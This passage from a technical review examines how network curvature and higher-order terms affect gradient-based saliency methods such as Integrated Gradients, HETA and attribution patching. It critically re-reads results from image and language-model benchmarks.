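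Lower curvature limits how much the gradient can change nearby. If C is at most δ everywhere and the input moves by a distance r, then

‖∇f(x + r) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ rδ·exp(rδ)

where r inside the gradient stands for the displacement itself. For short distances, the relative change is roughly at most r times C(x). A displacement of 0.001 could thus change the gradient by about 27 per cent in the standard network and 2.5 per cent in the one with the lowest curvature. Srinivas and colleagues added random noise with lengths from 0.001 to 0.1 and found that the gradients of the low-curvature networks were about ten times as stable, in line with the formula.

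These distances are tiny compared with those in SmoothGrad and IG. If the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image run from 0 to 1, SmoothGrad's usual noise of 10 per cent moves the image by about 5.5, and the line from a black image to a uniform mid-grey one is about 28 long. At those larger distances, the limit is too loose to rule anything out, even with a C of 25. The experiment shows that lower curvature makes the gradient map steadier very close to the input. It does not show whether lower curvature would also make SmoothGrad or IG agree more closely with a single gradient.

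### Raising the learning rate

A network's curvature also depends on the learning rate η, which scales the steps that stochastic gradient descent takes when it updates the weights. Large steps overshoot narrow valleys in the loss, so training tends to settle where the loss is flatter, with a sharpness of at most about 2/η. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, combine this with earlier results that link sensitivity to the weights with sensitivity to the input, and conclude that a higher learning rate should also lower the curvature with respect to the input. Their proof shows an average trend near the end of training, under assumptions that include smoothness, so the network trained at the higher rate may not have the lower curvature in every pair.

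They tested this on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained from scratch. They explained the logarithm of the class probability. For 500 images per network, they searched for a small perturbation that turned the map as far as possible while barely changing the output. They scaled both maps to length one and measured the distance between them, which is 0 for maps with the same direction and 2 for opposite ones. They also repeated the measurement with random perturbations. The results for ResNet-50 were:

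| Map | Searched: normal rate | Searched: high rate | Random: normal rate | Random: high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| IG | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The high learning rate made all three maps steadier, and accuracy rose from 77 to 83 per cent. The effect on the transformer's gradient map was smaller, and the searched score fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

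For gradient × input and IG, random perturbations changed the maps more than the searched ones did. A successful worst-case search should change the maps at least as much as random noise of the same size, so either the search fell short or the perturbations differed in size. The search may have failed because it relies on second derivatives, which in a ReLU network come only from the softmax and the logarithm and so give no information about nearby kinks. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues switched to softplus during their search to avoid vanishing second derivatives, but Mehrpanah and colleagues consider this unnecessary for log-probabilities. It is safer to rely on the random results here, which show a reduction of about a third for the gradient map rather than five sixths.

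Mehrpanah and colleagues also tried smoothing a network's activations after training. This lowered the searched score of ResNet-50's gradient map to 0.00, the best result of all, but accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the level of random guessing among ten classes. The map was perfectly steady because the network no longer responded usefully to the image.

### What retraining changes

A retrained network may rely on different parts of the image, so its maps could change even if curvature had no effect on saliency methods. Smoothing a trained network avoids retraining, but it can still change the function the network computes while leaving the weights the same, as the fall to 10 per cent accuracy shows.

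The training studies include some controls. Srinivas and colleagues kept accuracy nearly constant, and their low-curvature network without the gradient penalty had slightly larger gradients than the standard one, so smaller gradients cannot explain its lower curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues varied only the Hessian penalty and found that the Hessian shrank while the size of the weights barely changed. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training when each network reached the same training loss.

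These controls make it more credible that curvature affects stability, but none of them keeps the gradient map at the original input the same. The two ResNets with matched training loss had accuracies of 77 and 83 per cent, so their predictions must have differed on at least 6 per cent of the test images. Networks with similar accuracy can also behave very differently. Removing AlexNet's biases lowered its top-5 accuracy by less than one point, but when Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of the test images, the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply while the bias-free version's did not change.

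The objection is much weaker against the main result on biases, because Hesse and colleagues compared IG with gradient × input within each network. Whatever a network has learned affects both maps, and the proof that the maps agree when the network has no biases holds for any weights.

We can see the role of biases without retraining. Suppose we follow the line from zero to the input in an ordinary ReLU network, but scale all the biases in the same proportion as the input. Every neuron's value then scales in that proportion too, so the network crosses no kinks and the average gradient equals the gradient at the input. Each feature gets its gradient × input score, and the biases get the rest of the output. For the neuron max(0, x − 1) at x = 2, x gets 2 and the bias gets −1, which add up to the output of 1. If we hold the bias fixed, as IG does, x gets 1, even though the network at the input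 is the same in both calculations.

Researchers could make the same kind of comparison within each of the low-curvature networks, computing the rank correlation between the gradient map and SmoothGrad, and between gradient × input and IG. They could then check whether the pairs agree more closely as curvature falls. Differences in what the networks have learned could still affect the result, but researchers would no longer mistake them for a difference between methods.

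## Comparisons of whole methods on image and language models

Most benchmarks run complete saliency methods on the same networks and inputs and rank the results. Engineers can use these rankings to choose a method, but the top method usually differs from the others in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell whether higher-order terms explain its rank. Two papers, one on image classifiers and one on language models, still cite benchmark results as evidence that higher-order terms matter.

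### Counting Taylor principles

In 2020, Deng and colleagues asked whether methods that satisfy more of their Taylor principles also make better maps. They assessed six methods, counting two kinds of occlusion separately:

| Method | Principles met |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | None |
| Occlusion of single pixels or of patches | Correct assignment, in part |
| DeepLIFT | Low approximation error |
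| IG | Low approximation error, correct assignment |
| Expected Gradients | Both of these and an unbiased baseline |

Expected Gradients averages IG over many randomly drawn baselines.

The MNIST experiments measured infidelity for a perceptron and two convolutional networks. The ImageNet experiments measured how well each map located the main object for VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet-18. The localization score was the share of the n highest-ranked pixels that fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object, where n was the number of pixels in the box. The test used only images whose box covered less than 33 per cent of the picture, so a random ranking would score below 0.33. Methods that met more of the principles tended to have lower infidelity and better localization.

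The evidence for the strong relationship that Deng and colleagues describe is limited, because it comes from only six methods and other properties change along with the principles. Expected Gradients differs from IG in its baselines, which are unrelated to the order of the Taylor terms. Patch occlusion gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so it highlights solid blocks, which fill a box well whatever terms they contain. The fairest comparison is between gradient × input and IG, which share a multiplier if the baseline is zero, but they differ on two principles at once.

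The ImageNet results are especially weak evidence about higher-order terms because all three networks use ReLU, so if the maps explained logits, there were almost no such terms to include. The number of principles each method satisfies is also unsettled. A year later, the same group concluded that DeepLIFT assigns terms correctly after all, which would give it the same count as IG.

Expected Gradients may have explained a different quantity from the other methods. The paper describes adding Gaussian noise to the image as a common way to draw its baselines. With these baselines, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the image and the average output over noisy copies, whereas IG scores with a black baseline add up to the difference between the outputs at the image and at a black image. The multiplier xᵢ − bᵢ is also pure noise, so every feature of a linear function gets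 an expected score of zero, as with SmoothTaylor. For f(x) = x², the expected score is −σ² at every input.

### How HETA scores a word

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* makes a more direct case for second derivatives. Its method ranks the earlier tokens of a text (words or parts of words) by their influence on the next token that a language model predicts. The score of token i is

Scoreᵢ = Mᵢ(βSᵢ + γIᵢ)

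where β and γ are both ½ by default. The three components are:

- Mᵢ, the gate, which follows attention through the layers from token i to the predicted token and takes account of how large the passed-on values are. The gates of all tokens add up to one.
- Sᵢ, the curvature term, which measures the size of the second derivatives of the predicted token's log-probability with respect to token i's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model.
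- Iᵢ, the masking term, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token shift when token i is masked. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions.

None of HETA's terms is a first derivative, so HETA is not a gradient map with a second-order correction. Its masking term compares outputs for inputs a finite distance apart, as occlusion does, so it responds to effects of every order. Curvature is therefore only one of several possible reasons when HETA outperforms IG.

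HETA estimates the size of the Hessian from its products with random vectors, as Dombrowski and colleagues do. Each vector has entries of 1 or −1 for token i's embedding and 0 for all other tokens. HETA sums the absolute values of each product's entries for token i, then averages these sums over several vectors. It can instead replace the Hessian with a Gauss–Newton approximation, which needs only first derivatives of the logits.

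This procedure uses only the block of the Hessian that pairs a token with itself. Suppose two tokens have one-number embeddings, u and v, and the output is f = uv. The only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, ∂²f/∂u∂v = 1, which the procedure leaves out. Both tokens therefore get a curvature term of zero, although the output is a pure interaction between them. The paper's appendix defines the curvature term over whole rows of the Hessian, which would give each token 1, but its algorithm computes the smaller block. That block includes interactions between different dimensions of one token's embedding, but for interactions between tokens, HETA has to rely on masking and the gate.

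### Where the gradient and the Hessian both vanish

The paper's main argument for using the Hessian is that the gradient can be close to zero even where a larger change to the input would alter the output. Its example is softplus, log(1 + e^z), at a very negative z, where the slope is almost zero but raising z far enough changes the output considerably.

The second derivative is almost zero there too. At z = −10, both derivatives are about 0.000045. If z rises by 12, the output rises by 2.13. The first-order term predicts a rise of 0.0005, and adding the second-order term raises that to 0.004. The paper's expansion is exact because it uses the Hessian at some unknown point between the two inputs, but HETA computes the Hessian at the input itself.

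The example matters because HETA explains a log-probability. With two possible next tokens, the log-probability is minus a softplus of the difference between their logits. At a probability of 0.999, its slope with respect to that difference is 0.001 and its second derivative is −0.000999. The curvature term shrinks as the model becomes more confident, as the Hessian of the loss did in Singla and colleagues' work. Masking an essential token can still change the probabilities a lot, so the masking term should dominate the scores for confident predictions.

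A second example in the appendix uses max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) with a baseline of (−1, −1) and an input of (0, 0). The gradient and IG both assign zero to both features, which the paper counts as a failure. But the output is zero at the baseline, at the input and everywhere between them, so there is no change in output for IG to attribute. The Hessian at the input is also zero.

Second derivatives do help at a peak. At x = 0, the function 1 − x² has a slope of zero but a second derivative of −2, which shows that moving x in either direction lowers the output. A peak is a narrower case than the flat regions in the paper's examples.

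### Alignment scores above one

One of the paper's tests uses 2,000 artificial passages. Each combines part of a story summary with a science text, followed by a question that the science text answers. A good saliency map for the first answer token should highlight the evidence in the science text and ignore the story. The alignment score is the total score of the evidence tokens minus that of the story tokens, after scaling the map so that all scores add up to one.

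| Method | Qwen2.5, 3B | GPT-J, 6B | Phi-3, 14B | Llama-3.1, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.41 | −0.44 | −0.52 | −0.39 |
| IG | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.41 | −0.28 |
| ReAgent | 3.50 | 3.60 | 3.35 | 3.78 |
| HETA | 4.65 | 4.80 | 4.25 | 5.10 |

HETA's results are impossible under that definition. Its scores are never negative, so if they add up to one, the alignment score must lie between −1 and 1. A method with signed scores could exceed 1. For example, if the evidence scored 3 and the story scored −2, the total would be one and the alignment score would be 3 − (−2) = 5.

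The experiment probably used a different scaling, perhaps one that sets the highest score in each map to 1. The paper's sample maps support this guess. Several words in one passage score at least 0.5, and no more than two could if the scores summed to 1. With that scaling, the alignment score grows with the number of highlighted evidence tokens. The order of the methods may still be informative, but the gap of 5.14 between HETA and IG is not a difference in shares of the map. ReAgent, which treats the model as a black box and uses no Hessian, also scores far above IG.

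GPT-4o and GPT-5 labelled the tokens needed to answer each question, and two human experts who checked 200 passages found about 93 per cent of the labelled tokens correct. However, the labels identify what a reader needs, which may differ from what the model used. The evidence also always comes after the story, so a method that favours recent tokens has an advantage.

HETA also leads on three existing datasets. One of them, LongRA, has distracting sentences inserted between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". On LongRA with GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 and IG scored 1.87 on Soft-NC, which perturbs tokens according to their scores and tracks the model's output. HETA's masking term suits this test because it measures nearly the same thing. The lead was much smaller in a conventional deletion test on the same model and dataset, where HETA scored 0.60, IG 0.52 and GiLOT (a method based on optimal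 transport) 0.59.

### Removing the Hessian from HETA

Ablations, which remove one component at a time, are better evidence about curvature than the comparison with IG. However, the main ablation in the HETA paper never removes only the Hessian. The paper attributes a fall in Soft-NC from 9.78 to 3.12 to the removal of curvature, but the lower-scoring version keeps only the gate, so it also lacks the masking term.

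A later table does remove each component separately. It averages results over all four models:

| Method | Evidence in top five | Deletion score | Overlap with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Without the Hessian | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Without masking | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Without the gate | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| IG | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

For the first column, the experimenters copied internal activity from a text with the evidence into a similar text without it and checked whether any of the method's top five tokens came from the evidence. For the second, they replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one and deleted tokens in order of score.

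Removing the Hessian lowered every result, so the curvature term affected which tokens ranked highest, but it was the least important of the three components on all three measures. Without it, HETA kept between two thirds and three quarters of its lead over IG. Most of the lead therefore comes from the gate and the masking term.

Another test replaced the Hessian with squared gradients and kept the other two components. With GPT-J, the deletion score fell from 0.61 to 0.52 and the overlap with the labelled tokens fell from 0.89 to 0.81. This is the best evidence in the paper that second derivatives add information that first derivatives lack. However, squared gradients and second derivatives differ in magnitude, so the swap also changes the curvature term's weight relative to masking. The paper does not report adjusting β to compensate.

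Some of the ablation results are hard to reconcile. Giving every token the same gate only multiplies all the scores by a constant, so it should produce the same ranking as removing the gate. But when active sentences are made passive, the paper reports a rank correlation between the original and new rankings of 0.68 without the gate and 0.61 with equal gates. This gap of 0.07 is larger than the stated variation between runs, which is below 0.04. The two versions must therefore differ in some way that the paper doesn't describe, and the version without the Hessian could also have undescribed differences.

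### One gradient or many inside language models

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares one-point and averaged gradients more closely. It proposes a method that learns to rank a model's internal components, mainly attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers between attention steps). The paper tests this method against others on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which has 12 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B and tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

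Each example pairs a prompt with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer. Gradient × input here is attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a component's activity between the two prompts by the gradient at the original prompt. IG multiplies the same change by the average gradient along the line between the prompts. Expected Gradients, as Arora and colleagues use it, takes one gradient per example at a random point on that line, and averaging over hundreds of examples covers the whole line.

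The main measure keeps the highest-ranked components and replaces the activity of the rest with their activity on the counterfactual prompt. The score is how much of the model's preference for the original answer remains, averaged over selections of different sizes. A random ranking scores about 0.25, and scores exceed 1 when the preference is stronger than in the intact model. A second measure, compactness, gives more weight to small selections and considers only whether the model still prefers the original answer to the alternative. The table shows averages over all 12 combinations.

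| Method | Gradients per example | Main measure | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| IG, 5 points | 5 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IG, 10 points | 10 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| IG, 30 points | 30 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| GIM | 1 | 1.31 | 0.42 |

The methods in the first five rows use the same output, endpoints and multiplier, so the differences between their results must come from the points at which they take gradients. Comparisons of whole methods rarely come closer than this to isolating the weights of the Taylor orders. The results agree with Zhang and Wang's finding that IG with ten gradients greatly reduced the error of a first-order estimate.

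With too few points, numerical error can make averaging gradients look less useful than it is. For Qwen2.5 on the names task, IG did no better than chance with 5 points but scored 1.37 with 10. One possible reason is that the sum always includes the gradient at the original prompt, which has a weight of one fifth with 5 points and one tenth with 10.

Once there are enough points, their exact weights seem to matter little. Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step of their method amounts, on average, to a form of IG that gives most weight to the middle of the path. The method scored 1.33 without learning, close to ordinary IG's score, and 2.06 with learning, so even the best gradient methods left much room for a better ranking.

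### Halving the products

AttnLRP and GIM do as well as IG on the main measure using only one gradient, computed at the original prompt. They change how the gradient passes back through the network, including through products, which are common in transformers because attention multiplies activations. For a product uv and a zero baseline, gradient × input credits all of uv to u and all of it again to v. AttnLRP and GIM halve the gradient to each factor, so each gets credit for half of uv, as in IG.

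The benchmark includes a nearly direct test of this rule, because another method, RelP+QK, follows the same rules as AttnLRP but does not halve the products in attention. RelP+QK averaged 0.85, against 1.32 for AttnLRP. Halving raised the score from 0.28 to 1.21 on addition with Llama, but made almost no difference on the names task with GPT-2 (1.41 and 1.40).

These results suggest that overcounted products in attention cause much of the trouble with one-point gradients in these models. If so, gradient × input fails because it gives too much weight to some higher-order terms, and one can correct this without computing second derivatives or averaging along a path. The GIM paper also attributes the trouble to the softmax in attention, which saturates and leaves almost no gradient, so GIM softens the softmax during the backward pass.

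### The same model on different tasks

Arora and colleagues added tasks on grammar and arithmetic for Llama, still ranking attention heads and MLP blocks. The results on the main measure show how much the value of averaging depends on the task:

| Task | Gradient × input | IG | Expected Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, simple sentences | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Verb agreement within a relative clause | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
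| Addition | 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Arithmetic with months | 0.14 | 1.08 | 1.03 |

For grammar tasks, a single gradient was as good as an average of gradients. For arithmetic, it was slightly worse than a random ranking, which scored 0.17 and 0.18, and the benefit of averaging was very large. The measured benefit of averaging would therefore depend on which of these tasks a benchmark included.

The size of the components also matters. When Arora and colleagues ranked individual MLP neurons on four grammar and four arithmetic tasks, gradient × input averaged 1.49 on the main measure and IG averaged 1.47. On compactness, IG scored 0.60 and gradient × input 0.48, with a wider gap on addition alone (0.51 to 0.27). The main measure mostly reflects large selections of neurons, where the two methods do equally well. IG is better at finding the few neurons that matter most, which is what people usually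 want from a saliency map.
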